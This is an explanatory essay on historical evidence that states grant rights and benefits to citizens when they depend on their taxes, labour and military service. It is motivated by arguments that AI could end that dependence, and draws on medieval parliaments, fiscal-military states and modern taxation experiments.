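# Historical evidence that states serve citizens when they need their soldiers, workers and taxes

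## The claim that states serve the people they depend on

Governments need the people they rule to serve as soldiers, work on farms and in mines and factories, and pay taxes. Many historians and political scientists think this need explains a good part of what ordinary people have received from governments over the past few centuries, including the vote, legal rights, schools and pensions. A king who wants money for a war has to bargain with the people who have it, and a government raising an army of millions has to give men some reason to serve.

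A state depends on a group to the degree that its revenue, output or security would fall if the group stopped contributing. Every state so far has depended on people to some extent, so what would happen without that dependence used to be a mostly theoretical question. Writers on artificial intelligence now argue that machines may come to supply the work, military force and taxable income that states need, and that governments would then lose their main reason to treat ordinary people well. Whether they are right depends largely on whether states treated people well in the past because they needed them.

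### Two versions of the claim

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply the argument to economies, cultures and states. They call a social system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. Voters deliberately keep governments aligned through elections, but Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on people may matter more, though it is less visible. Governments cannot function without people's labour, taxes and military service, so they have to keep people capable and at least tolerably willing. A government that wants to compete economically needs an educated workforce, so it builds schools. A government that wants a motivated mass army has reason to extend political rights to the population it recruits from. Kulveit and colleagues also argue that authoritarian governments' investment in schooling and the rule of law in South Korea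 and Taiwan helped bring about democracy two generations later.

Even dictators depend on at least the people who staff the police and the army. A government that badly mistreats the population its soldiers come from risks having those soldiers turn on it, or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues expect these constraints to weaken as machines take over the work of soldiers, police and officials.

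In places, "Gradual Disempowerment" attributes nearly all of people's good treatment to dependence. It says the fit between social systems and human interests has been stable "only because of the necessity of human participation". The word "only" matters because if dependence was one support among several, alongside courts, norms and the fear of revolt, then losing it would weaken people's position without necessarily wrecking it.

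Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful actors look after people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who holds power, by voting or by credibly threatening the regime. A government that relies on taxes gets richer when its citizens do, so it pays for schools, roads, courts and a safety net. The citizens who benefit then gain the bargaining power to ask for more. The title refers to the resource curse, the hypothesis that resource wealth makes countries less democratic, worse governed or poorer. Drago and Laine expect AI to affect governments much as oil does, but more strongly.

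They also describe a slower process, in which competition between states selects how states are organised. Their example comes from McInnes and colleagues' *Anarchy as Architect* (2024). Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could carry bronze weapons, and that elite dominated the battlefield. Iron could arm a large part of the population. Massed infantry displaced the charioteers, power spread out, and economic inequality fell. This process doesn't require anyone to strike a bargain, because states that keep an uncompetitive form of organisation lose to their rivals.

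Dependence can lead to better treatment in three ways. A government may invest in people because healthy, literate people produce more. It may bargain with people who could otherwise refuse to contribute. Or it may lose out to rivals that make better use of their populations. Only bargaining requires that people be able to refuse. Investment doesn't, since even a slave owner can invest in a slave's training.

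### The scholarship behind it

Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly on war and the growth of states, and the political scientist Margaret Levi on taxation. They also cite Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani on rentier states, which live mainly on outside income or natural resources rather than taxes on their citizens' work. Drago and Laine cite Terry Lynn Karl and Miguel Centeno on why governments with resource money have little reason to tax their people.

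Kulveit and colleagues summarise Tilly as showing that reliance on citizens drove states to become more inclusive. Tilly's own account puts more emphasis on conflict. In *The Emergence of Citizenship in France and Elsewhere* (1995), Tilly argues that European armies and navies grew so large after about 1750 that rulers turned away from mercenaries and drew troops, and the taxes to pay them, from their own populations. People resisted, in ways ranging from foot-dragging to open rebellion, and rulers responded with repression, persuasion and bargaining. Out of that struggle came citizenship, which Tilly defines as enforceable rights and obligations between a state and its members. Tilly had already argued in a 1985 essay that popular resistance to coercive exploitation forced would-be rulers to concede protection and accept limits on their own action. On this reading, the need for soldiers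 and money started the process, but people won concessions because they resisted.

Levi's work helps explain why rulers do not just take what they want. In *Conceptualizing Legitimacy*, Levi, Tyler and Sacks argue that people who accept a government's right to rule are more likely to obey it. They describe paying taxes and enlisting as "quasi-voluntary", meaning that people choose to comply, although the state could punish them if they did not. A reviewer quoted by the University of California Press draws attention to the focus of Levi's *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988) on how rulers balance the revenue they extract against their subjects' compliance. Compliance affects revenue because a ruler who has to send troops to every farm will spend much of the tax on collecting it.

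### Being needed and having leverage

Leverage is a group's ability to gain something by withholding its contribution. It requires that someone depend on that contribution, since nobody makes concessions to recover what they can do without. The group must also be able to refuse to contribute, a condition the AI literature tends to cover only briefly.

Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, analyzed the difference with a simple game. A government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen, perhaps a right or part of her income. She can accept the loss, which gives her a payoff of 0. She can exit, which gives her E. Exit includes emigrating, working less, moving her savings or voting for the opposition. Or she can protest, which lowers her payoff by c. If she protests, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her, and if it ignores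 her, she chooses again between exiting and staying. The government values her continued loyalty at L, which is always positive.

The way to solve the game is to start at the end. Suppose the government has ignored her protest. If E is zero or less, she stays, because leaving would make her no better off. The government then has both the thing it took and her loyalty, worth 1 + L together. Giving in would have left it with L alone. Since 1 + L is bigger than L whatever the size of L, a government never gives in to someone who cannot leave, however badly it needs her. If E is above zero, she leaves, and the government keeps only the 1. Now giving in pays, provided L is greater than 1. (She will bother to protest only if winning, which is worth 1 − c to her, is at least as good as leaving straight away.)

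In this game, the government's need for the citizen gets her nothing by itself, however great that need is. The model is simple, and real rulers often do not know which of their subjects could leave. Clark, Golder and Golder show that this uncertainty can help people who cannot leave, because a government that takes their threat seriously may give in. Still, the basic result fits at least one famous case. Before 1989, most observers thought the East German government was stable and fairly independent of its people, who stayed quiet. In May 1989 the border between Hungary and Austria opened, which gave East Germans a way out. They took to the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark, Golder and Golder argue that the government had needed its people all along but could ignore them while they had nowhere to go.

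The game has only one citizen, but in practice people have to refuse together, because a single conscript or coal miner who walks off usually changes nothing. The sociologist Frances Fox Piven (2008), in *Can Power from Below Change the World?*, argues that everyone who contributes to a system of cooperation has potential power over those who rely on it, including the people who clean the toilets and mine the coal. She adds that this power usually stays latent. To use it, people first have to see that others need them, which is hard when the prevailing view is that everything important comes from employers or husbands. They also have to organise, often despite opposing ties to family, church or party, and usually have to break rules written to keep them at work. Piven's examples of such rules range from England's labour statute of 1349 to bans on strikes. Finally, they have to survive the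 stoppage, because they rely on the system too.

Put together, these arguments suggest four conditions for leverage:

1. The state, or the elite that runs it, needs the contribution.
2. The people who make it can withhold it together.
3. Forcing it out of them is costly.
4. No substitute is at hand.

A mine owner may depend as much on slaves as on miners who can strike. Piven notes that when Peruvian copper miners struck in May 2007, the price of copper in New York rose to its highest level in 11 months. A slave's owner could legally flog him for stopping work, and could buy a replacement. Slaves did run away, work slowly and rebel, so they usually had some leverage, but none of it came from a recognised right to refuse work.

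A state can need soldiers or workers without needing particular people to fill those roles. A king always needed an army, but he did not need his own subjects in it as long as he could hire enough foreigners. By Tilly's account, rulers turned to their subjects as mercenaries became less attractive. Substitutes can also come from within a country. Tilly mentions employers who seek out foreign workers partly because the threat of expulsion makes those workers harder to organise. AI would be a substitute on a far larger scale.

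A state may also depend on only some of its people. In Clark, Golder and Golder's example, Mexican governments between 1876 and 1929 accommodated the technically sophisticated industries, whose skilled people could move elsewhere, and preyed on the general population. It is therefore more useful to ask which people a state depends on, and for what, than whether it depends on "the people" as a whole.

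### Votes or pensions, bargains or threats

Responsiveness is how far government action follows what citizens want. It can take the form of political power, such as votes, offices and legal rights, or of benefits, such as schools, pensions and health services. Kulveit and colleagues mention public education and political rights in the same sentence, and Drago and Laine list good schools alongside free speech and fair courts. But a government can easily supply one form without the other. For example, it may provide schools because it wants literate workers, yet have no wish to hear those workers' opinions.

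Tilly rates states from 0 to 1 on how broad citizenship is, how equal it is, how far the government must consult citizens, and how well citizens are protected from arbitrary treatment. A state can score high on some of these measures and low on others. He calls a state with broad and equal citizenship but no consultation or protection a populist dictatorship, and he points out that Mussolini and Hitler both emphasized the bonds of citizenship. He links domestic taxation to broad citizenship and consultation, and domestic recruitment of soldiers to broad citizenship. He links protection against arbitrary treatment to alliances between classes and civilian control of the army, although he thinks these too grew partly out of military expansion. So even in the theory on which the AI argument draws most, paying taxes and serving in the army do not lead directly to every kind of right.

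There is a similar split over why rulers grant rights or benefits. Under the exchange mechanism, they do so in return for a contribution such as taxes or military service. Under the threat mechanism, they do so to avert revolt or disruption, whether or not they need anything from the people involved. Strikes are hard to classify because they withhold a contribution and may also frighten the government. Protests by the unemployed fit the threat mechanism more clearly. Piven describes how jobless Argentines in the piquetero movement, whose labour hardly anyone needed at the time, blocked roads until the government introduced unemployment subsidies.

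If rights came mostly from exchange, they should be at risk once the state no longer needs what people contribute. If they came mostly from the threat of unrest, people could lose their economic importance and keep their protection for as long as they could still cause serious disruption. Kulveit and colleagues, and Drago and Laine, recognise this and argue separately that AI would also help governments suppress unrest. Evidence about taxes or labour does little to settle that claim, which is about policing and weapons.

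Both mechanisms share a weakness called the commitment problem. People have little reason to believe a ruler's promise of future benefits if he can break it once the need or the danger has passed. Drago and Laine use this against the hope that fear of revolt will protect people, since a regime that buys off its opponents can go back to repressing them later. The objection applies equally to exchange, because a king who grants rights to raise an army may not want to honour them after the war. The vote can help by giving people a regular way to punish a broken promise, but governments have taken votes away too.

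### What the evidence would have to show

The claim can be tested against history, at least roughly. If a state comes to depend more on a group, that group should afterwards receive more political power or benefits. If the state comes to depend on the group less, the group should receive less or lose some of what it had.

It is easier to show when citizens gained something than to show that they gained it because the state needed them. If military service won men the vote, one would hope to find politicians giving service as their reason, or men liable for service getting the vote before men who were exempt. A country that widened its franchise (the rules on who may vote) after a war fits the claim, but it also fits other explanations, because wars also bring defeats, revolutions, new taxes and bursts of nationalism. Countries also copy one another. Tilly himself says that later states could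 adopt Western models, with support from outside powers, without repeating Europe's path of war and struggle. A good test compares places or groups that differ in how much the state needed them but are alike in most other ways.

Counting protests does not show who has power. In an extended version of Clark, Golder and Golder's game, the government first decides whether to take anything from its citizens. A government that needs its citizens and knows they can leave takes nothing, so they have no reason to protest. Citizens who cannot leave do not protest either, because it would be pointless. Cases where people's ability to refuse changes suddenly, as in East Germany, are better evidence than protest counts.

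The four conditions can make the claim impossible to disprove if historians judge a group's leverage only by how the state treated it. Whenever a state needed a group and treated it terribly, a defender of the claim could reply that the group must have lacked leverage. That will sometimes be true, but historians need evidence other than the outcome to establish whether people could organise, how hard it was to coerce them and who could replace them.

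Falling dependence matters most for the AI argument, but the evidence on it is likely to be thinner, because most of the classic cases concern states that needed their people more and more. Dependence quite possibly helped people win rights that then survived without it, because voters, courts and parties had gained the means to defend them. Norway, for example, was a settled democracy when it found oil and remained one. No state in history has stopped needing people entirely, and even the oil monarchies still need them to run the wells and guard the palace. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of dependence is hard to judge because nobody has ever seen it absent.

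## How rulers' need for war taxes gave taxpayers a say

Medieval subjects expected a king to live off his own lands, rents and court fees. These were often enough in peacetime but rarely covered a long war, so a king at war had to ask other people for money. Many historians think Europe's parliaments grew out of those requests. Moore's *Revenue, State Formation and Quality of Governance* describes a view that goes further, in which the great change in modern western European history was rulers' move from living off their own property to living off regular taxes on private incomes, rather than the rise of capitalism or modern bureaucracy. The new kind of state is often called a fiscal-military state, because its taxes, borrowing and administration grew mainly to pay for war.

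### From war to assembly

The usual account starts with the cost of war. *Different Paths to the Modern State in Europe* (Karaman and Pamuk, 2013) reviews a large literature on how constant warfare in early modern Europe produced new weapons, training and tactics, which required ever larger and more expensive standing armies. A ruler who couldn't pay for such an army risked losing his lands to one who could.

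A ruler who needed war taxes had to take a share of other people's property, and he usually had a poor idea of who owned what. A merchant could understate his stock, bury his coins or send his next cargo to a different port. A landowner couldn't hide a field, but he could pressure the collector, who was often a neighbour or a client. In *Of Rule and Revenue*, Levi assumes that rulers take as much as they can within three limits: their bargaining power against the people who hold the resources, the cost of assessing and collecting a tax, and how much they value future income compared with income now. War can weaken the third limit, because a king who may soon lose his throne has little reason to protect future trade and may seize whatever he can find.

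Seizing wealth is expensive and works badly when repeated, so rulers also negotiated. They called the main taxpayers together, explained the war, listened to complaints and offered something in return for a grant. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), Tilly writes that English kings did not want to create a powerful Parliament, but made concessions to the barons, and later to the clergy, gentry and townsmen, while trying to persuade them to pay for wars.

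Karaman and Pamuk explain that a regular assembly had advantages over private deals because its members could share information, check that others were paying too, and act together if the ruler broke his word. Their ability to act together eased the commitment problem, because a king who cheated an assembly would face all of its members at the next meeting instead of a single merchant.

Eighteenth-century Britain is the standard example of where this could lead. *The Sinews of Power* (1989), by the historian John Brewer, describes a state with heavy taxes, a large professional revenue service and a huge public debt, most of it run up in wars. People were willing to lend because Parliament voted the taxes that paid the interest. By Karaman and Pamuk's figures, English central tax revenue, measured in silver, grew more than 60-fold between the early sixteenth and late eighteenth centuries,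 against more than 15-fold in France. English taxpayers had more say than French ones, but Parliament's control over taxation did not keep their taxes low.

### Why movable wealth gets better terms

Some taxpayers were better able to bargain than others. *A Note on Taxation, Development and Representative Government* (Bates and Lien, 1985) models a government that needs revenue and the people it wants to tax. In the model, the government may gain by deferring to those people's views on policy, because they will then pay more willingly. Bates and Lien expect people with more mobile assets to get better terms.

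A sketch much simpler than Bates and Lien's own model is enough to show why. Suppose a taxpayer has wealth *W* and the ruler demands a share *t* of it. The taxpayer can put a share *m* of the wealth beyond the collector's reach. If the ruler consults nobody, the taxpayer moves everything he can, and the ruler collects

*tW*(1 − *m*).

If the ruler gives him a say in policy, he leaves a fraction *s* of his movable wealth where the collector can find it. The ruler then collects

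*tW*(1 − *m* + *sm*).

The concession brings in an extra *tWsm*. But the ruler also loses some value, *K*, by sharing control, so he concedes only if *tWsm* is greater than *K*.

Suppose a landowner and a merchant each own property worth 1,000 coins, and the tax is 20 per cent. The merchant can move 80 per cent of his property, but the landowner can move only 10 per cent. If they have a say in policy, each will leave three quarters of his movable wealth where the ruler can tax it.

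| | Landowner | Merchant |
|---|---|---|
| Tax paid without a say | 180 | 40 |
| Tax paid with a say | 195 | 160 |
| Ruler's gain from conceding | 15 | 120 |

If sharing control with either man is as bad for the ruler as losing 50 coins, he will consult the merchant and ignore the landowner. The landowner pays more in both cases, but he gets no say because he would have paid nearly all of it anyway. A taxpayer with no way of escaping (*m* = 0) gets no say however rich he is. Wealth helps only someone who can move part of it. The ruler would consult a landowner ten times as rich, because the gain would be 150 coins.

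A ruler facing defeat may value each extra coin four times as highly as in peacetime. The landowner's 15 coins are then worth 60 to him, so he consults both the landowner and the merchant. After the war, he gives up more by consulting the landowner than he gains, so he has a reason to stop. He has no such reason to drop the merchant, who would move his money away again. A promise made under the pressure of war is therefore most believable when the people who received it can still move their money out of the ruler's reach in peacetime.

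The game in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* has the same logic. Clark, Golder and Golder expect owners of capital to have more influence than workers, even where a government depends equally on both, because capital is usually easier to move.

The sketch leaves out armed resistance. A medieval baron could not move his estate across the Channel, but he could fortify it and fill it with armed men. Much of the historical dispute is over whether parliaments arose more because some people could move their wealth abroad or because landowners could fight.

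### What the figures show

Karaman and Pamuk collected central tax revenues for 12 European states between 1500 and 1799. They measured revenue per person in days of an unskilled worker's wages, to allow for changes in prices and incomes. In the early sixteenth century the typical state took less than five days' wages per person a year. By the end of the eighteenth century France, England, Spain, Venice, Austria and Prussia took between 10 and 20 days' wages, and the Dutch Republic took more than 20. Poland-Lithuania and the Ottoman Empire still took less than five.

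War seems to have pushed taxes up. Across 217 decades of data from these states, one extra casualty a year per thousand people was associated with about two more days' wages in tax per head. The average was only 0.15 casualties per thousand, so the effect is smaller than it sounds. Karaman and Pamuk regard this estimate as a lower bound, since states copied one another's wartime innovations and their method removes any change that affected the whole continent at once. They also think the effect is probably causal, because many of the wars were set off by dynastic accidents and diplomatic blunders that had little to do with that year's taxes.

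States where an assembly controlled taxation did not collect significantly more or less revenue than states without one. Karaman and Pamuk found a difference only when they accounted for how urban each economy was. War raised revenue more under representative government in more urban economies, and more under authoritarian government in rural ones. Their explanation is that merchants stood to gain from a state strong enough to fight for trade and colonies, while landlords feared losing their hold over land and labour. Because an assembly made either group better organised, they argue, it helped rulers raise revenue where merchants were powerful and hindered them where landlords were.

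War taxes did not always require consent. Prussia and Austria both reached the middle group without a parliament like Britain's. In Poland, the ruling nobles had too much say for the state to compete with its neighbors. Their powerful assembly kept central taxes very low, and by 1795 Prussia, Austria and Russia had divided the whole country among themselves.

In *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, Gennaioli and Voth (2015) draw on data from 374 battles and offer an explanation for why the pressure of war strengthened some states and destroyed others. As long as money did not decide wars, a good tax system was mainly something for a neighbour to capture, so the threat of attack discouraged rulers from building one. When new military technology made money more important, internally united states invested in tax collection, while divided states, for which centralising was too costly, stopped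 competing. Their argument concerns the growth of the state, which can happen without taxpayers gaining a say.

Cox, Dincecco and Onorato provide the most direct evidence on where parliaments came from. They studied 37 European monarchies between 1000 and 1599 and traced their part in nearly 850 conflicts. They dated a parliament's birth to when representatives of towns joined a council of nobles. These births were systematically related to a monarchy's participation in war and to the trade potential of its main towns, as one would expect if kings at war sought commercial money. This can't quite prove that kings invited trading towns because their wealth could move, since those towns were also rich, and a king might have invited them for that reason alone. Cox and colleagues also found that parliaments appeared only after towns had formed communes, or self-governing associations, so townspeople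 could already act together before the king invited them.

Møller (2017), in *State Formation, Regime Change, and Economic Development*, presents the puzzle behind the political scientist David Stasavage's work as why much of Europe managed without assemblies if they were so useful. Stasavage (2010), in *When Distance Mattered*, explains this largely by the difficulty of travel. When roads were slow and messages expensive, taxpayers in a compact state could meet often and monitor the ruler, but taxpayers in a large one could not. Using maps of state boundaries and populations from 1250 to 1750, he found that geographic size strongly affected the form representation took. Rulers of large kingdoms needed money for war just as much as rulers of small ones, but subjects of large kingdoms had a harder time organising.

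Where taxpayers gained a say, it may have helped their states win wars. *The Budgetary Origins of Fiscal Military Prowess* compares coalitions that had credible budgets, roughly those that a parliament could hold the government to, with opponents that had none. Excluding draws, the coalitions with credible budgets won 79 per cent of these wars and 73 per cent of those fought in Europe. These win rates are not adjusted for other strengths that states with such budgets may have had.

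### Did English kings bargain or command?

The political scientist Deborah Boucoyannis thinks the bargaining story is wrong about how representation began. *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation* (Boucoyannis 2015) argues that lasting parliaments arose where the king was strong enough to make powerful people attend and pay taxes. *Birth of Representative Institutions* (2017) points out that most accounts instead hold that representation depends on the strength of the groups facing the king.

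In England, Boucoyannis's main case, Magna Carta was less clearly a trade of rights for taxes than it appears. King John had lost a war in France and needed money when he granted his barons the charter of rights in 1215. But the barons were reacting to a king who had already been taxing them very effectively. By Boucoyannis's figures, John had raised more than six times what his predecessor raised over thirty years, even after adjusting for inflation. The charter contained no demand for a parliament, and only two of its sixty-three articles dealt with taxation, both of which were dropped from later versions.

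In the century after Magna Carta, the Crown traded promises to respect the charter for grants of tax. Parliament had to ask for the charter's reconfirmation forty times by 1400, which suggests that kings often didn't keep these promises. The Crown continued to collect taxes nonetheless. An ordinance of 1311, nearly a hundred years after the charter, named Parliament as the place where the king would obtain consent, but this was already the practice.

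Attending Parliament was at first mostly a chore. The king ordered counties and towns to send representatives with full power to bind them, so that nobody back home could later reject a tax that had been agreed on their behalf. Communities paid the representatives' expenses, which for a knight could be double the daily wage for military service. Few early representatives served a second term. Re-election became more common from the 1310s, as Parliament gained power, and by the early 1400s outsiders wanted seats so much that new laws were passed to keep them out.

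French taxpayers also bargained with their kings. Local delegates often claimed they had no authority to agree to anything and had to go home to consult. French assemblies asked whether a war was really necessary, demanded that taxes stop when it ended, and in some cases got refunds when the danger never arrived. In 1355 the Estates, France's national assembly, agreed to pay for defence in return for regular meetings, control over the money and higher taxes on nobles. The deal collapsed because the nobles did not comply. After 1614, no French king held a national assembly until 1789, the year of the Revolution. Boucoyannis concludes that hard local bargaining kept the national assembly weak. The English Crown got far more out of its subjects. In the 1290s it could match the French in men and money with less than a fifth of the population.

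Boucoyannis's explanation nearly reverses Bates and Lien's. People who can avoid a tax have little reason to spend weeks arguing about it at Westminster. English barons held their land from the king and could not avoid his demands, so they had reason to organise and limit his power. Her later book, *Kings as Judges*, argues that royal courts were central to this, because parliaments lasted where a ruler could deliver justice across social groups and tax the most powerful people.

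Boucoyannis's argument is a serious objection to the idea that weak, needy kings handed out rights, but it does less damage to the broader claim that dependence gave taxpayers leverage. She accepts that once Parliament existed, bargaining helped people keep rights and extend them to others. Even in 1215, the barons won Magna Carta because they could fight a king who had just lost a war. That is closer to forcing concessions by threat than to trading taxes for rights, but John's need for money and men helped make the threat dangerous.

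Geography also complicates her comparison. England was more compact than France, and the shorter distances made it easier for a king to enforce attendance and for taxpayers to attend. We can't tell from two countries alone which of these effects mattered more.

The two accounts may explain different events. Many Continental rulers invited towns to assemblies earlier than English kings did. Town representatives were active in León from the late 1180s, and 130 towns sent delegates to the assembly of Castile and León in 1295. Boucoyannis argues that these rulers turned to towns because they were too weak to tax their nobles, and that the towns could not later defend the assemblies on their own. Commercial wealth could therefore get people invited to an assembly without making them strong enough to preserve it.

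### Rulers who found another source

An assembly loses its power over money when the ruler finds a better source. According to evidence that Karaman and Pamuk cite, American silver's contribution to Spain's central treasury peaked at about 25 per cent in the late sixteenth century and stayed under 15 per cent in other periods. Drelichman and Voth have argued that even this made Spanish monarchs less dependent on the Cortes, the assembly that granted them taxes. That is plausible, because an assembly's bargaining power comes from the part of the budget the king can't fund without it. Another source of revenue can therefore weaken all taxpayers' bargaining position even if it replaces only some of their taxes.

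In 1653 the estates of Brandenburg, the core of the later Prussian state, granted the elector money for a standing army. In return, he confirmed the nobles' privileges, including their power over the peasants on their land. His government later collected taxes without asking the estates. The peasants, who bore much of the tax burden, ended up with less protection from their lords.

For 175 years, the French Crown raised money through taxes, borrowing and deals with provincial assemblies, without calling the national Estates. Brittany, Burgundy and Languedoc kept their assemblies until the Revolution and raised a good deal of money for the Crown. When royal credit ran out, Louis XVI had to summon the national Estates for 1789, and he lost control of them within weeks. The French case therefore supports the theory better at the end of this period than earlier.

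Foreign loans can also let rulers put off giving taxpayers a say. In *Blood and Debt* (2002), Miguel Centeno argues that the wars of independent Latin America did little to build strong states. Governments mostly fought limited wars and paid for them with foreign loans, customs duties and printed money rather than by taxing their own elites. In *Pawned States* (2022), Didac Queralt argues more broadly that nineteenth-century governments could borrow cheaply in London and other financial centres, which let them fight without raising taxes at home or sharing power with taxpayers.

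Loans have to be repaid, so borrowing sometimes only delays the argument over taxes. But Queralt argues that governments which defaulted often avoided that argument altogether by handing foreign creditors control over customs or other sources of income. Foreign lenders wanted their money back and had no particular reason to demand a parliament in Bolivia or Egypt. Britain also borrowed enormous sums, but it owed much of the money to its own wealthy subjects, whose interests Parliament represented.

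Rulers could also find a substitute for their subjects' military service. In *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) find that Western European kings began to stay in power longer than Muslim rulers well before 1500, and trace this to how each raised armies. European kings relied on landed nobles who brought their own fighting men, so they had to reach agreements with those nobles. Many Muslim rulers bought slaves from outside their realms and trained them as soldiers, known as mamluks. Mamluks had no local estates or families to support them, so a sultan who had enough of them could give less weight to local elites.

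The length of a reign is an indirect measure of how far a ruler had to share power, and the two regions differed in many other ways. Still, the use of mamluks is a clear case of a substitute removing a group's leverage. The ruler now depended on the mamluks instead. In Egypt they overthrew the ruling dynasty in 1250 and governed the country themselves, and the local population did not get its bargaining power back.

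### Who gained a say

Very few of the people who paid for Europe's wars got a seat in an assembly. Karaman and Pamuk describe politics before the nineteenth century as a game within the elite, with popular discontent a secondary concern until the French Revolution, industrialisation and mass armies. In England, representatives of counties and towns attended only six of the fifty parliaments held between 1258 and 1286. They became a permanent part of parliament only after 1327, and they too came from the better-off. From 1430 a man needed freehold land worth forty shillings a year to vote in a county election.

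People without property also paid taxes. Eighteenth-century Britain relied heavily on excise duties on everyday goods such as beer, salt, soap and candles. A labourer could hardly avoid these duties, since the producer or seller had paid them before he bought anything. In most places, he could not vote. This matches the numerical example: people who could not escape a tax could pay it all their lives without gaining any influence over how the government spent it. Researchers have used experiments to test a separate question, whether paying taxes makes ordinary people today demand more of governments.

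The expulsion of England's small Jewish minority shows what could happen when a ruler no longer needed a group's money. The Jews could not refuse the Crown's taxes and had no representatives in Parliament, but for a time they were extremely valuable to the Crown. By Boucoyannis's account, their wealth peaked in the 1240s, when it equalled a third of all the coin in circulation. By 1258 the Crown had taken more than half of their capital in taxes. In 1290 Edward I asked Parliament for the largest tax of his reign. Parliament demanded that he expel the Jews, and he did so within months.

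Historians have often read the expulsion of the Jews as a sign of Parliament's growing power. Boucoyannis points out that it cost the king almost nothing, because the community was by then too poor to bring him much revenue. That helps explain why he had so little reason to refuse, but not why people wanted the Jews expelled. Hostility towards Jews was widespread, and rulers with no parliament to please expelled them as well.

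## Whether paying taxes makes people demand more of government today

Eighteenth-century labourers paid excise duties but could not vote, and nobody can now find out whether the duties made them want the vote. Several researchers have studied the effect of taxes on people alive today by taxing one group, or pretending to, and comparing it with another.

The idea that taxation leads to better government assumes that paying taxes makes people demand more of the government than they otherwise would, and that a government that relies on taxes gives them more. The first can be true without the second. In Clark, Golder and Golder's game, a government ignores protests from citizens who have no way out, so a tax could make those citizens angrier without getting them anything. The experiments test whether people demand more. Evidence on whether governments give more comes mostly from comparing local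 governments or whole countries, which makes it harder to tell cause from effect.

### Kananga's first property tax

Before 2016, no modern Congolese government had asked most people in Kananga, a city of about a million, for a formal tax. Then the provincial government lost its diamond-rich territory when the country redrew its provinces. Its revenue fell by 40 per cent, according to the finance minister, and the governor turned to the property tax.

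Weigel used this campaign as an experiment in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020). The government chose at random which neighbourhoods its collectors would visit first. The collectors went door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the money on the spot. Most owners owed about $2, roughly a day's income for a typical household. In the remaining neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry, and practically nobody did. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 per cent to 11.6 per cent.

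Weigel then measured whether people would go to some trouble to give the government their views. Residents of taxed and untaxed neighbourhoods received invitations to town hall meetings with officials, or forms for rating the government that they had to take to a box in the city centre. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in transport and lost time. In untaxed neighbourhoods, 16 per cent of people attended a meeting or handed in a form. The tax campaign raised this by 5 percentage points, or nearly a third. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading over that time.

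Most participants in the taxed neighbourhoods had not paid the tax. Households that the collectors had registered participated more than those they had missed, but registered households that paid were no more likely to participate than those that did not. Weigel's main explanation is that people were bargaining. About a third of the comments at the meetings explicitly demanded better government in return for paying taxes. One person asked why people should pay "when the roads are in such disastrous condition".

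This fits Bates and Lien's model, in which a government gains by consulting people who can keep their money out of its reach. Homeowners in Kananga could withhold the tax by telling the collector to come back later, since the government rarely punished those who did not pay. But people who had already paid also came to the meetings, although they could no longer bargain by withholding that year's tax. Weigel suggests that the campaign also convinced some residents that the government was now capable enough to be worth influencing.

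Kananga's residents were meeting a tax collector for the first time, so the experiment's results may not apply to places where people have paid taxes for generations. The International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) suggests that participation might fall again as people get used to being taxed. Weigel also did not measure whether the government built more roads or schools in response. Officials usually plan these projects for areas larger than a neighbourhood, through budgets that take years.

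### Simulated taxes in Indonesia and Uganda

A visit from a tax collector costs people money, shows them that the government exists and gives them a demand they can refuse, all at the same time. Experiments with small simulated taxes can separate these effects, but they are less like real politics.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, studied 1,863 people in Blora, a district of Java that got most of its money from the central government and expected more from oil. For taking part, one group received 14,000 rupiah (about $1.40) and paid 4,000 of it to the district as a simulated tax, while the other received 10,000, so both ended up with the same amount. Canvassers told the first group mainly about the share of the district's budget that came from taxes, and the second mainly about the share from transfers and natural resources. Half of each group also saw figures on how the district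 spent its money. These were mostly bad news, since people had guessed that 55 per cent went on services and programmes for citizens and the true figure was about 30 per cent.

The simulated tax made people somewhat more interested in what the government was doing. In the taxed group, 81 per cent wanted to learn more about the budget, compared with 76 per cent in the other. Paler also gave everyone a postcard for rating the district government, which they could drop in a mailbox about ten minutes' walk away. The taxed group was no more likely to return it, but the tax did affect what people wrote. Among those who had not seen the spending figures, the share demanding better government, minus the share saying they were satisfied, was 6 percentage points higher in the taxed group. Among those who had seen the figures, the tax made no clear difference.

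Showing untaxed people the spending figures raised the same measure by 7 points, about as much as the tax did. People whose public services are funded by oil money may therefore still object to waste if someone tells them about it.

Loomas and colleagues reran Paler's code on the original data in 2022. The *Keeping the Public Purse* page in FORRT's online record of replications lists seven of eight claims as reproduced at least approximately and one as not reproduced. This checks the calculations, but not whether people elsewhere would react in the same way.

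*Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) used laboratory games in Kampala, Uganda, that removed bargaining. In these games, 296 people played citizens, each paired with a leader. In the tax version, the citizen earned 10 units and paid 5 in tax, which the experimenters doubled to give the leader a fund of 10. In the grant version, the citizen earned 5 and the leader received a fund of 10 from outside. Either way, the citizen had 5 units and the leader had 10. The leader decided how much of the fund to pass to the citizen, who could then pay 1 unit to take 4 away from the leader. Citizens could not refuse the tax and faced a new leader each round, so they could never make money by punishing one.

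Martin expected taxed citizens to punish more because people generally feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. In her model, citizens judge the outcome against their income before tax. Their gain or loss is

*x* = *G* − *ty*,

where *G* is what the leader passes on, *y* is income and *t* is the tax rate. Suppose a loss feels twice as bad as an equal gain feels good, and the leader passes on 3 of the 10 units.

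| | Grant game | Tax game |
|---|---|---|
| Gain or loss if the leader passes on 3 | 3 | −2 |
| How that feels | 3 | −4 |
| How it would feel if the leader passed on all 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Satisfaction lost through the leader's selfishness | 7 | 9 |

The leader has kept 7 units in both games, but the taxed citizen minds more. The greater her sense of loss, the more satisfaction she gets from punishing the leader, and she does so if that satisfaction outweighs the cost.

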